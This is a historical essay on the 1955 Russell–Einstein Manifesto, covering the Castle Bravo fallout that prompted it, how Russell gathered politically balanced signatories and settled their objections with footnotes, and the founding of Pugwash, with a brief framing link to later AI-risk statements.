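# The Russell–Einstein Manifesto and Pugwash: how eminent scientists made nuclear risk respectable, and what AI risk statements copied

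## Why was it risky for scientists to warn about nuclear war before 1955?

The Russell–Einstein Manifesto is a short public warning about nuclear war that the British philosopher Bertrand Russell read to the press in London on 9 July 1955. Eleven people had signed it, nearly all of them scientists, including Albert Einstein, who had died in April. The signatories warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and they called on scientists to meet and look for ways to avert it. In July 1957, twenty-two scientists from ten countries, including the Soviet Union and the United States, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. That meeting grew into the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, a series of private meetings that won a share of the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. People who now warn about advanced artificial intelligence have borrowed from both the manifesto and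 the meetings.

Before 1955, scientists took a risk when they opposed their own government's weapons, used the word "peace", or associated with Soviet colleagues. The manifesto is often said to have made nuclear catastrophe respectable through legitimation, the process by which a subject that was risky or embarrassing to raise becomes one that serious people may discuss. But scientists had described the atomic destruction of cities in newspapers and magazines since 1945, often under their own names, and few people disputed that the bombs could do it.

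### From the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission. A neutron enters a uranium or plutonium nucleus and splits it into two lighter ones, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split other nuclei. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them, and the chain reaction needs no heat to start. A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear weapon, gets much of its energy from fusion, in which light nuclei join. These nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only when they collide at enormous speed, which requires temperatures like those inside stars. Designers used an atomic bomb as the trigger to produce this heat.

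The hydrogen bomb differed in kind from the atomic bomb because its power had no upper limit. In *The Hydrogen Bomb*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Hans Bethe (1950) explained that the weapon's power grows with the amount of heavy hydrogen it carries. Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project (the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs), took as his example a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. The radius of severe blast damage grows with the cube root of the power, so it would increase from one mile to ten. The radius of lethal burns grows with the square root, so it would increase roughly thirtyfold, to twenty miles or more. One such bomb could obliterate almost all of greater New York, Moscow or London.

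Bethe was less worried about lasting radioactivity, except that a designer could choose a bomb casing that would become highly radioactive in the explosion, and the wind would then carry the remains over a large area. Four years later, a casing did cause a radioactivity problem, but in a different way.

### Castle Bravo and the ash on the *Lucky Dragon*

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test code-named Castle Bravo. The planners expected a yield of about six megatons, equivalent to six million tons of TNT, but the bomb produced fifteen. The explosion vaporised some ten million tons of sand, coral and water, according to the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024), and the debris formed a radioactive cloud a hundred miles wide. Radioactive debris that a nuclear explosion throws into the air is called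 fallout, and it can settle far away. The authorities had to evacuate more than 230 people from three atolls, one of which, Rongelap, became uninhabitable.

The Japanese tuna boat *Lucky Dragon No. 5* was about 87 miles from the explosion, with 23 men aboard. It was 14 miles outside the declared American danger zone, according to Distillations' *Atomic Tuna* (2026). Gritty white flakes fell on the deck for two hours. When the boat reached its home port two weeks after the test, the men's skin had blistered and their hair was falling out in clumps. The radio operator died in September. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, suggested that caustic coral had caused the burns. He privately told officials that he suspected the boat of spying for Moscow.

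By May, chemists under Kenjiro Kimura at the University of Tokyo had identified about thirty radioactive species in the ash, including uranium-237 (Mizukawa, 2015, *Late Japanese physicist stirred international opinion against nuclear weapons*). This isotope typically forms when very fast neutrons, such as those from fusion, strike ordinary uranium-238. Yamazaki (2013), in *Reporting to Europe the suffering from radiation exposure*, treats this point as central to the story. Yasushi Nishiwaki, an Osaka biophysicist who had measured the boat and crew himself, took the data around Europe with money that local anti-bomb groups had raised. At a radiobiology conference in Liège at the end of August, he gave a memorandum to Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist in London who had left the Manhattan Project during the war.

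Rotblat inferred the bomb's design from the amount of radioactive debris in the ash. There was far more than the fission trigger of a hydrogen bomb could produce, and fusion does not leave fission fragments. The surplus had to come from further fission, most likely in an outer shell of ordinary uranium, whose atoms the fast neutrons from fusion would split in huge numbers. So the bomb had three stages, fission, then fusion, then fission again, and the last stage made it extraordinarily dirty. In *The Hydrogen Bomb*, written for a Catholic review, the scientist Hodgson (1955) reported the further conclusion that the uranium shell, not fusion, was the main source of the bomb's power.

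Rotblat (2001) wrote in *The Early Days of Pugwash* that American officials tried to conceal this feature. Anyone with a sample of the dust could soon discover it. Hodgson cites the Atomic Energy Commission's report of February 1955, which said that a lethal quantity of radioactive dust had covered some seven thousand square miles. In May 1955 the British physicist Sir John Cockcroft (1955), in *Radiological Hazards*, put the radioactive output of a hydrogen bomb at 100 to 1,000 times that of an atomic bomb. Such a weapon endangers people who live far from any target and whose governments have no part in the conflict. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a standstill on tests. Rotblat took his findings to Russell, who warned of the danger in a BBC broadcast in December 1954.

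### The scientists' movement and why it stalled

Scientists had organised against the danger long before the Bravo test. In June 1945, a committee at the Chicago branch of the Manhattan Project, led by the physicist James Franck, sent a report to the US Secretary of War. The Franck Report, written mostly by the chemist Eugene Rabinowitch, urged the government not to use the bomb against civilians and called for international control of nuclear energy. The government bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August. In November, 515 scientists who had done war research at Harvard and MIT publicly called for international control and warned of an arms race (*Savants Seek International Atom Control*, The Harvard Crimson, 1945). Local groups such as this merged into the Federation of American Scientists. In December, Rabinowitch became editor of the new *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and he stayed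 until his death in 1973.

For a while these scientists had a policy to support. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, a 1946 American government plan that Rotblat describes as an outcome of the scientists' debates, proposed an international authority for nuclear energy and the disposal of all existing bombs once controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected the version that the United States brought to the United Nations, and by 1948 the talks there had failed. The movement had relied almost entirely on agreement between the two powers, and it now had no proposal that both would consider.

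British scientists also had difficulty issuing warnings through their own organisation. Sixteen scientists, including Rotblat, founded the Atomic Scientists' Association in March 1946, and it began with a memorandum on international control much like the American plan. Rotblat wrote that after the British government decided to build its own bomb, the association's vice-presidents who were close to the establishment held "a virtual veto" over antinuclear statements. He was its executive vice-president and hardly a neutral witness, but *Transnational Professional Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War in Britain*, by the historian Christoph Laucht (2017), describes arrangements that would have had much the same effect. The governing council could act only by unanimous agreement, and several officers, including Cockcroft, worked for the government. The association also sent statements on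 contentious matters to the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, a state body, for approval before publication.

The association gave up its freedom to object in exchange for access to senior officials, so cowardice alone does not explain its restraint. Cockcroft and two other members also sat on the government's Advisory Committee on Atomic Energy, where, Laucht shows, they pressed the association's aims on those officials. By Rotblat's account, the exchange was not worthwhile, because the group had no influence on policy and dissolved in 1959.

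### What "respectable" could mean

A warning about nuclear war can be respectable in three senses: people in authority accept the danger as real, scientists can speak about it in public without harming their careers, or it is acceptable to discuss it with Soviet scientists. These senses are easy to confuse, but in early 1955 warnings were much more respectable in some than in others.

The danger was already largely accepted. Strauss himself told a press conference on 31 March 1954 that a hydrogen bomb could destroy a city. American officials stubbornly played down the fallout, but nobody in government denied that the weapon would be catastrophic for its target.

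Whether a scientist could safely speak in public depended on who he was and what he said. In 1950, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test, President Truman ordered the hydrogen bomb. Bethe soon wrote in an article that using it would be mass slaughter, comparable to the wars of Genghis Khan. He kept his standing and later worked on the bomb. Dissent could also get a hearing. In February 1950 the council of the Federation of American Scientists asked for a high-level commission to rethink atomic policy from the start, and reporters asked Truman about the proposal at a news conference.

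Less eminent people had more reason for caution. American law had treated atomic knowledge as secret since 1946, and a scientist could get into trouble for repeating what physicists everywhere already knew. Time's *H-Bomb 'Secrets'* reported that many were afraid to discuss the hydrogen bomb at all because they had seen colleagues attacked for it. Harold Shapiro wrote about the Bravo test in *Experiment in Annihilation* (1954) under the name Jules Laurents. His son says he used a pseudonym because he feared McCarthyism, the hunt for communists in American public life. In Britain, the study *'What did you do to them Klaus?'* argues, the exposure of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, led others to question the loyalty of several of his colleagues.

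J. Robert Oppenheimer was the most conspicuous case. He had directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, and after the war he chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission. In October 1949 the committee recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb. The advice was confidential, and giving it was the committee's job. Oppenheimer also did not oppose the bomb consistently, and *Nationalism, Activism, and Moralism* (Mairson, 2018) notes a letter in which he called it "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". In the spring of 1954, within weeks of Bravo, a hearing examined his loyalty, and the Commission then revoked his security clearance. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the decision rested on supposed flaws of character, namely his association with progressive causes and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, and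 had nothing to do with mishandling secrets. The US government vacated the ruling only in 2022, when the Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022) acknowledged a flawed process that had broken the Commission's own regulations. A young physicist in 1954 could infer that a public campaign against the bomb would be reckless, since the country's most famous weapons scientist had lost his position partly over advice he gave in private.

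### The trouble with "peace"

Opponents of the bomb also risked being associated with communists. In March 1950 the communist-led movement that became the World Peace Council launched the Stockholm Appeal, a petition for an absolute ban on atomic weapons under strict international control. It asked the world to treat any government that used one as a war criminal. The appeal called for disarmament, which abolishes or cuts weapons, rather than arms control, which limits their number, type, testing or use while states keep them. The organisers claimed over 273 million signatures, a figure that Marx Memorial Library's *The Threat of Nuclear War and the Stockholm Appeal* repeats with sympathy. The signatories reportedly included every adult in the Soviet Union, which suggests that people there did not all sign freely. The US government dismissed the appeal as Soviet propaganda.

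Western suspicion had some basis. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb the previous August and had no intention of giving it up. The movement's president, the Nobel laureate Frédéric Joliot-Curie, ran France's nuclear programme and belonged to the French Communist Party. He told a party congress that a truly progressive scientist would never give any of his knowledge for war against the Soviet Union. Sillen (1950) quoted the statement with approval in a communist monthly. The French government dismissed Joliot-Curie that year.

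The suspicion also spread to people who had kept their distance. The novelist Thomas Mann refused to sign the Stockholm petition and protested when a peace congress in Warsaw elected him to its presidium in his absence. But he had written Joliot-Curie a sympathetic letter, and Time's *The Way of the Dupe* still presented him as a typical victim of communist manipulation. After this, anyone in the West who used the word "peace" about nuclear weapons risked being accused of working for a front organisation, one that claims to be independent but is directed by a government or party. *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) shows that the later leaders of Pugwash used the word very carefully for this reason, and that critics still attacked them as communist stooges.

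### No contact with the other side

Of the things that could make scientists' warnings respectable, discussion with Soviet scientists was the hardest to get. *Control of Atom Bomb*, a press dispatch of July 1948, reported that the council of the Atomic Scientists' Association saw no hope of an early agreement on the bomb and wanted better contacts between scientists in Eastern Europe and the West. Rotblat wrote that this was impossible under Stalin, when Soviet and Western scientists had almost no relations.

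Before 1955, scientists lacked what was later called Track II diplomacy, which means unofficial policy talks between well-connected people from rival states who do not represent their governments. Such talks can serve as a back channel, an unofficial route for ideas or messages between governments. By 1946, American and British atomic scientists had arguably formed what the political scientist Peter Haas later called an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about a problem and whose advice governments use. They agreed on international control, and officials in Washington took up the idea. But the network had no Soviet members, which was a serious gap because its main proposal required Soviet consent.

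Soon after Stalin died in March 1953, Rabinowitch, for the American federation, and Rotblat, for the British association, began to plan a conference that would include Soviet scientists. By 1955 they had worked out an agenda covering the hazards of nuclear energy in war and peace, its international control, and the responsibility of scientists, but they still had no conference. Russell's initiative produced one.

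## How was the manifesto written, and who agreed to sign it?

Russell and Rotblat met on 13 April 1954, six weeks after Castle Bravo, on a BBC television programme about the hydrogen bomb. Rotblat explained the physics and, as he recalled in *Bertrand Russell and the Pugwash Movement* (1998), gave viewers the official account that the bomb was fairly clean. When he later worked out that it was extremely dirty, he felt bad about having misinformed them. Hill and Butcher (2011) write in *Joseph Rotblat Founding the Pugwash Movement* that the BBC wanted Russell to return to the subject and proposed that he debate a popular footballer. Russell refused and wrote his own talk instead.

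Six or seven million people heard Russell's talk "Man's Peril" on BBC radio on 23 December 1954. The earliest version of the manifesto is a typed copy of the talk with heavy corrections, as Bone (2001) reports in *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s*. But the talk made a different practical proposal, that neutral states set up a commission of inquiry into the effects of nuclear war. Russell had India in mind, and he came away hopeful from a meeting with Nehru in London early in February 1955. He seems to have thought this plan more promising than any statement by scientists until the Indian government backed out in late March.

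### The letters of early 1955

At first Russell doubted that a scientists' statement would do any good. In December he told a correspondent that it would have no influence in Russia unless all the signatories were communists or communist sympathisers. Two letters from physicists helped change his mind.

Max Born, who had just won a Nobel Prize, wrote from Germany on 21 January. He suggested a statement by Nobel laureates from several countries and supplied a list of names. His reason was that he felt responsible "for what physics has collectively done", although he had never taken an active part in nuclear physics (Nickerson, 2013, *Taking a Stand*). Born also saw that the broadcast was only a general warning and that physicists needed to suggest something positive. A week later he wrote that his health was too poor for him to organise the statement himself.

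Joliot-Curie's letter followed on 31 January. He was president of the World Federation of Scientific Workers, an association founded in 1946 and close to the communist movement. He asked Russell to back an international conference of scientists, which would then prepare a statement. Russell answered on 4 February that he preferred a declaration by a few eminent men. Bone suspects that Russell expected few Western scientists to attend anything the federation organised. Russell took care over this reply. The catalogue of his papers, in *BRACERS Record Detail for 58710*, lists a version typed on the back of Joliot-Curie's letter and four more corrected drafts.

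Russell wanted the communist physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie to sign, and told him it was very important that the signatories have "no common political complexion". A warning from anti-communists alone would look like Western propaganda in Moscow, and one from communists alone would look like another Stockholm Appeal, the communist-backed petition of 1950 against nuclear weapons. If people from both camps signed the same account of the danger, readers on either side had less reason to think it was politically motivated.

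Russell could make this approach more safely than most because his record made it hard to portray him as a communist sympathiser, though some critics later tried. He had published a book against Bolshevism in 1920 and had more recently written anti-communist booklets for a series that the British Foreign Office subsidised. In the late 1940s he had even seemed willing, at least in private, to coerce the Soviet Union into accepting international control of atomic energy.

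### Einstein's signature

On 11 February Russell wrote to Einstein that eminent scientists "ought to do something dramatic" to make the public and governments grasp the danger. Einstein replied five days later that he agreed with every word. He also accepted the idea of political balance, and thought people like Joliot-Curie could perhaps take part if others from the opposite camp offset them. In March he told Russell to take charge. Russell decided to ask only scientists. He explained to Einstein that their work had unintentionally caused the danger and that a wider list would make it much harder to avoid politics.

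Meanwhile Joliot-Curie had urged Russell to consult Eric Burhop, a physicist at University College London and a leader of the federation's British section. After Russell and Burhop met in early April, the draft no longer mentioned the neutral commission, and its opening paragraph called on scientists to "assemble in conference". Someone other than Russell wrote that paragraph by hand on the back of a typed sheet, and Russell then corrected it. Bone thinks the handwriting may be Burhop's. According to Hill and Butcher, Russell accepted the conference only reluctantly, to keep Joliot-Curie's support.

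Russell sent this draft to Einstein and seventeen other people on 5 April. Einstein signed it on 11 April and called it an "excellent statement" in his covering letter, reproduced in McMaster University's *Einstein's Approval of the Manifesto*. He died a week later. Russell heard the news from the pilot on a flight from Rome to Paris and assumed the plan would fall through. When he reached his hotel in Paris, he found Einstein's letter, forwarded from London.

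Russell told this story himself, and there is no reason to doubt it, but later accounts have overstated its importance. Russell wrote to Einstein and the others at the same time, although in Rotblat's version he began to look for other signatures only after he had Einstein's. The refusals that Nickerson found in Russell's papers include letters of 12 and 16 April, from before Russell knew that Einstein had signed. Einstein's name may well have helped with the scientists who answered later, but several of the most pointed refusals came in June and July.

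Einstein's death also meant that he could no longer approve amendments, so any substantial change to the text would have meant losing the manifesto's most famous name. Joliot-Curie accepted this in principle when he met Russell in Paris that same month, but he kept asking for changes until the night before publication.

### The eleven signatories

| Signatory | Field | Country in 1955 | Nobel Prize | Politics |
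|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max Born | Physics | West Germany | Physics, 1954 | Non-communist, uneasy about signing beside communists |
| Percy Bridgman | Physics | United States | Physics, 1946 | Non-communist; in 1939 he closed his laboratory to citizens of totalitarian states |
| Albert Einstein | Physics | United States | Physics, 1921 | Socialist and supporter of world government |
| Leopold Infeld | Physics | Poland | None | Worked in a communist state |
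| Frédéric Joliot-Curie | Physics and chemistry | France | Chemistry, 1935 | Member of the French Communist Party |
| Hermann Muller | Genetics | United States | Medicine, 1946 | Had worked in the Soviet Union and turned against it |
| Linus Pauling | Chemistry | United States | Chemistry, 1954 | Left-wing, willing to campaign alongside communists |
| Cecil Powell | Physics | Britain | Physics, 1950 | Had a reputation as a communist |
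| Joseph Rotblat | Physics | Britain | Peace, 1995 | Non-communist |
| Bertrand Russell | Philosophy | Britain | Literature, 1950 | Anti-communist |
| Hideki Yukawa | Physics | Japan | Physics, 1949 | Wanted to keep out of ideological conflict |

Nine of the eleven signatories had won Nobel Prizes by 1955, though Russell's was for literature. Their average age was 62, and Rotblat, at 46, was the youngest. He and Infeld were the two without a prize. Rotblat knew more about the weapon than most of the others. Infeld was the only signatory from a communist country, which made his name more useful for Russell's purpose than another laureate's would have been.

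The list was still unbalanced. Russell had one signatory from the Soviet bloc and none from the Soviet Union itself. Much of the communist representation came from Westerners, and it is uncertain how many of them were communists. Nickerson describes Powell as a communist, and Born wrote at the time that the whole Western world knew Powell and Joliot-Curie as communists. But Rotblat, who worked with Powell for years, counted Joliot-Curie as the only declared party member among the list's Western laureates.

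Born's name was missing when Russell released the manifesto. By late March Born had partnered with the chemist Otto Hahn on a separate declaration by Nobel laureates, and he suggested to Russell that they coordinate the two statements. Russell never answered. In April Born agreed to sign Russell's text as well, but he expressed so many reservations about Joliot-Curie and Powell that Russell seems to have read the letter as a refusal. Russell later apologised and added Born's name.

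The Born–Hahn statement, now called the Mainau Declaration, came out on 15 July, six days after Russell's, with eighteen sponsors. It was very similar in spirit, but its sponsors all had a strong Western orientation. Infeld, the only signatory of Russell's manifesto from a communist country, had advised Born to leave out known communists, telling him that an initiative by Western scholars alone would be of the greatest importance. Russell, whose own method was the opposite, welcomed the Mainau text but regretted that no communist had signed it.

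### The scientists who declined

At the press conference Russell said that none of the answers he had received were unsympathetic, which was a generous description. Most of the scientists who declined shared his fears, but their letters contain serious objections, and some show plain distaste for the other names on the list.

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on atomic structure, wrote in March that the perils were "now common knowledge" and asked what relevant new information a declaration could contain. Lord Adrian, a physiologist and Master of Trinity College, Cambridge, thought that a war with hydrogen bombs would bring back the dark ages, but that this "doesn't need scientists to point out". These letters are some evidence against the view that the manifesto had to establish the danger. Both men thought the danger was already obvious and doubted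 the value of a joint statement about it.

Other refusals concerned official work. Bohr worried that a declaration might interfere with the United Nations conference on atomic energy planned for that summer, where scientists from many countries would meet for open discussion. Adrian was unofficially involved with bodies studying the risks of bomb tests and wanted to remain an impartial adviser. Homi Bhabha, an Indian nuclear physicist, had a small group collecting data on the effects of thermonuclear weapons and did not want to commit himself before it had finished. Wolfgang Pauli, the Austrian physicist, instead doubted that a declaration would work. He wrote that scientists as an isolated group lacked the moral force to move governments, and that physicists disagreed too much among themselves to support such a resolution in large numbers.

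Three scientists objected to others on the list. Hahn wrote that the number of communists and Easterners on it would create a difficulty for him and harm the action he was planning with Born. Manne Siegbahn, a Swedish physicist, complained that the Eastern side had misused peace resolutions and conferences for propaganda. Russell did little to calm such fears in June, when he let a delegate read his speech at a peace congress the World Peace Council had convened in Helsinki. Harold Urey, an American chemist who had worked on the atomic bomb, told Russell on 7 July that he didn't object to communists from communist countries but disliked those from democratic ones, and mentioned Benedict Arnold, the American general who defected to the British.

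Urey gave the New York Times other reasons that month. He said that the effort was futile, that nobody could put the proposals into effect, and that everyone already knew what the statement contained. These reasons may all have been sincere, but they differed from his letter. That is a reason for caution about the politer refusals, because a scientist who did not want his name beside Joliot-Curie's could always say that the facts were well known.

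Alexander Haddow, a British cancer researcher, hesitated the longest. He first preferred to work through the United Nations. Two days before the launch, he wrote that he would feel out of place unless the British names (Russell, Powell and Rotblat) were more representative of the country's science. After publication, he wrote again to congratulate Russell. He said he stood by his decision not to sign for many reasons, but that Russell had taught him "a lesson in sheer courage".

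Russell most regretted the absence of the Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltzyn, the Chinese geologist Li Szu-kuang and Bhabha. Bhabha had explained his decision, but Rotblat wrote only that the scientists invited from the Soviet Union and China did not sign "for various reasons". Skobeltzyn was probably not opposed to contact with Western scientists, since Burhop reported in November 1955 that Skobeltzyn would probably join a committee to plan the conference, and he attended the first meeting at Pugwash. Without a Soviet signature, Russell could show that communists and anti-communists agreed about the hydrogen bomb, but not that Soviet and American scientists did.

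### What the signatories put their names to

The manifesto is short, and Russell wrote most of it in the plain, rolling style of the broadcast. After calling for a conference, the signatories say they are speaking as "members of the species Man, whose continued existence is in doubt". They acknowledge that almost everyone with political opinions has strong feelings about the struggle between communism and anti-communism. They ask readers to set those feelings aside, and promise to say nothing that would appeal to one group more than another. Russell kept closely to this promise, naming London, New York and Moscow as examples of cities that a war might destroy.

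The manifesto argues that the public, and even many people in authority, misunderstood the danger because they still thought of nuclear war as the obliteration of cities. In the passage that Arms Control Wonk's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* excerpts, the signatories call the loss of cities "one of the minor disasters that would have to be faced". If everyone in London, New York and Moscow died, they write, the world might recover within a few centuries. But the Bikini test had shown that a bomb could affect a much wider area than people had thought. A bomb could now be built that was 2,500 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and if it exploded near the ground or under water, its fallout would come down as deadly dust or rain.

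Russell carefully wrote that nobody knew how far the fallout would spread, and that no expert would call the worst results certain, only possible. But the best authorities were unanimous that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". The signatories added that the experts' opinions did not seem to depend on their politics, only on how much they knew, and that "the men who know most are the most gloomy".

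"Unanimous" was a strong word for the manifesto to use in 1955 about expert opinion that a war with H-bombs "might possibly" end the human race. In a letter Russell received that April, Adrian had predicted the breakdown of civilisation, not extinction, and he expected any later pronouncement on the radiation risk to emphasise how little scientists knew. But the words "might possibly" made the sentence defensible, because they limited the claimed agreement to the view that extinction could not be ruled out. That was difficult to deny while the behaviour of fallout was so poorly understood. Russell then treated the possibility as sufficient reason to act. An informed reader could accept the facts and still think that the phrase "universal death", which he used twice, made the outcome sound likelier than the evidence did.

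The signatories put their main demand as a question: "Shall we put an end to the human race; or shall mankind renounce war?" They did not think that banning the bomb would be enough. Once a war had started, they expected both sides to build hydrogen bombs again whatever they had promised in peacetime, because if only one side built them, that side would win. They welcomed an agreement to renounce nuclear weapons, as part of a general reduction of armaments, as a first step that would reduce tension and the fear of a surprise attack. But they treated this as secondary to the abolition of war, which they admitted would require "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty".

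The manifesto does not demand an end to nuclear tests, although Kraft and Sachse describe it as if it did. Bone notes that Russell was reluctant at the time even to press for an end to testing.

The closing resolution is surprisingly mild. In the text on the Nuclear Museum's website, it urges governments to acknowledge publicly "that their purpose cannot be furthered by a world war", and therefore to settle their disputes peacefully. Jason Dawsey, in the National WWII Museum's *Standing against "Universal Death"* (2023), finds that the argument quickly becomes moderate here and offers ordinary people almost nothing to do. Siegbahn had objected before publication that a resolution asking leaders to be peaceful would have little or no practical effect, because Eisenhower and the Soviet leaders had all declared that they hated war.

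Siegbahn was right that every government claimed to want peace, but the resolution invited the Soviet government to make a more specific public admission, one that had recently got its premier into trouble. In March 1954 the premier, Georgy Malenkov, had said that another world war would mean the destruction of world civilisation. His rivals insisted on the usual doctrine that only capitalism would perish. Bone writes that the charge of defeatism seriously weakened Malenkov, who had to resign in February 1955.

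### Keeping opponents on one page

Russell did not fully believe in the paragraph about renouncing nuclear weapons. He had added it by hand to the first draft, and he admitted to Muller in May that he had felt obliged "to conciliate Communist opinion". The Soviet government wanted a ban on nuclear weapons first. The United States and its allies wanted inspection before any disarmament. They had the larger nuclear arsenal but fewer soldiers, so they also wanted cuts in conventional forces to make up the difference. A paragraph that welcomed renunciation could therefore look like support for Moscow.

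Muller refused to sign the manifesto as it stood. The text could not change, so Russell let him attach a footnote saying he took the passage on arms reduction to mean a simultaneous, balanced reduction of all armaments. This brought Muller's position into line with the Western one without changing what the others had signed.

Joliot-Curie's objections took longer to settle. In June he sent Russell his own text, headed "Declaration", and *BRACERS Record Detail for 58834* records that Russell marked the differences on it. He sent a "Declaration" again on 4 July, then wrote that he feared he could not sign after all. Russell begged him to come to London, but he was too ill. At half past eleven on the night before the press conference, his colleague Pierre Biquard arrived from Paris to negotiate for him, with Burhop also present. Russell later told Rotblat that next to Biquard, Burhop was "the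 bluest of Tories", which suggests that Biquard bargained hard. Russell writes in his *Autobiography* (1969) that they reached agreement some time after midnight. He offered to add notes for Joliot-Curie, as he had for Muller, and promised to include the notes when he read the text aloud. Biquard accepted and signed on Joliot-Curie's behalf.

The printed manifesto has two notes by Joliot-Curie. In the first, he added "as a means of settling differences between States" to the question of whether mankind will renounce war. This limited the pledge to wars between countries, so it did not cover revolutions and uprisings against colonial rule, which communists were not prepared to condemn. In the second, he added that limits on national sovereignty must be agreed by all and in the interests of all. Pro-Soviet groups regarded supporters of world government, including Russell, as stooges of American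 imperialism, so a communist could not easily sign the sentence about sovereignty without such a guarantee.

Brief footnotes allowed Muller and Joliot-Curie to disagree openly with a phrase or two while endorsing the rest of the manifesto. This solved a common problem with joint statements, where the organiser must either weaken the text until nobody objects or keep it strong and lose signatories. Russell could not change the text because Einstein had died after signing it, and he did not want to lose signatories because he wanted a balance of communists and non-communists. The footnotes also made the agreement more believable, since readers could see that neither man had simply given in to the other side.

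### Caxton Hall, 9 July 1955

Russell released the manifesto at Caxton Hall in Westminster. Kraft and Sachse place the event at the Guildhall, in the City of London, but this must be a slip. The typed transcript of the press conference has Caxton Hall in its title, Pugwash lists the sound recording under the same name, and Rotblat, who chaired the meeting, described the building in detail.

The organisers first booked a small room there, because Russell feared that few journalists would come. As word spread that something important was about to happen, they moved to a larger room and finally to the largest hall, which was full on the day. Rotblat had spent the week with friends in Bray, a village in Ireland. One evening he found a message telling him to report to the police station. He went nervously, and learned that Russell had been trying to reach him and that the station had the only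 telephone in the village. Russell wanted him to chair the press conference because he expected technical questions about the bomb, and Rotblat was the only signatory who had worked on the Manhattan Project.

The journalists had many questions, and by Rotblat's account Russell answered them himself with wit. Newspapers in many countries covered the manifesto, and hundreds of supportive letters and cables followed.

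### Russell, Born or Joliot-Curie?

Russell usually gets the credit. Rotblat wrote that it "must go to" him, and Russell's own short account goes straight from the success of the broadcast to his letter to Einstein, without mentioning Joliot-Curie. The historian Geoffrey Roberts disagrees. His chapter in *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2019), edited by Kraft and Sachse, traces the origins of Pugwash to Joliot-Curie and the World Federation of Scientific Workers. According to the editors' summary, Roberts gives Joliot-Curie a key role in both the conception and the wording of the manifesto.

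Russell told Time that he had especially appreciated Joliot-Curie's letter because it came from a well-known communist. According to the magazine, that letter gave him the idea of a joint statement by scientists from East and West. Born also has a claim to the idea, since he had proposed a statement by laureates ten days earlier. But Russell was already weighing the merits of a scientists' memorandum in December, before either man wrote, so somebody had probably suggested one by then.

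According to the drafts and letters, Russell wrote nearly all the prose, recruited Einstein, insisted on political balance and came up with the footnotes. The first paragraph's demand for a conference came from Joliot-Curie, through Burhop. Rotblat and Rabinowitch had been planning their own conference, but they did not put the demand into the manifesto. Joliot-Curie got little else that he wanted. He had wanted the federation to sponsor the statement and a conference to write it, but neither happened, and Russell rejected the changes he asked for in June and July.

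Without that short addition, the manifesto would have been an eloquent warning with a mild resolution at the end, and Born had already pointed out in January that a general warning was not enough. Rotblat's later accounts mention the changes that Russell rejected but leave out the one he accepted. Rotblat had spent decades defending Pugwash against the charge that it was a communist front, and it would not have helped to point out that the president of the World Peace Council had put the conference into its founding document.

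## Did the manifesto make nuclear catastrophe a respectable concern?

The manifesto got wide and mostly friendly coverage, but it did little to persuade people in power that a war with hydrogen bombs would be a catastrophe, because Soviet, British and American officials had already reached that view in the sixteen months before Russell's press conference. It more plausibly made it easier for scientists to speak in public and to meet Soviet colleagues, though fear of fallout and a thaw between East and West also helped. Even so, an outspoken scientist in the United States could still get into serious trouble five years after the manifesto.

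### The reception in July 1955

The historian Lawrence Wittner writes on History News Network that the press was sceptical at first but warmed to the manifesto, partly because of news that Einstein had endorsed it just before he died. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* also says that Einstein's death increased the manifesto's immediate impact. It adds that some of the attention was hostile, including from scientists who had declined to sign.

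On 11 July the New York Times published an editorial on the manifesto's "global patriotism", excerpted in Pugwash's *Audio* (1955). The editors agreed that a world war would now be "suicide for all concerned, aggressors and defenders alike", and they wanted an agreement not to go to war. This was close to Russell's own position, and it came from a newspaper that was clearly not communist. But the editors called the suicidal nature of war a "grim truth", as if readers already knew it, and thanked Russell only "to the degree that he has waked us up".

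Rotblat thought the press coverage and the hundreds of letters showed that the public approved of scientists taking an active part in world affairs. Letters are weak evidence for this, because people who write to the author of an appeal mostly agree with it. The public had also been asking scientists to speak for some time. In January 1955 Otto Hahn, the German chemist who had co-discovered nuclear fission, noted in his diary that people kept writing to ask why science was silent about atomic war. Horst Kant's *Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* describes the radio talk Hahn gave on 13 February about cobalt-60, a radioactive material that a specially built hydrogen bomb could spread as fallout. Stations in Denmark, Norway and Austria carried the talk, the BBC asked him to read it in English, and he received a great many letters.

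### What governments already believed

The Soviet premier, Malenkov, warned of the end of civilisation on 12 March 1954, less than two weeks after Castle Bravo. Time's *The Cold War* reported that this was news to the Russian people. Later that month Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb programme, and several colleagues drafted an article warning that hydrogen bombs threatened all life on earth. The leadership received the draft and kept it secret. The draft came too late to have prompted Malenkov's speech, though the physicists may have told him the same thing in private. The people who knew the Soviet weapon best had therefore reached Russell's conclusion more than a year before he published it, and they stated it more strongly.

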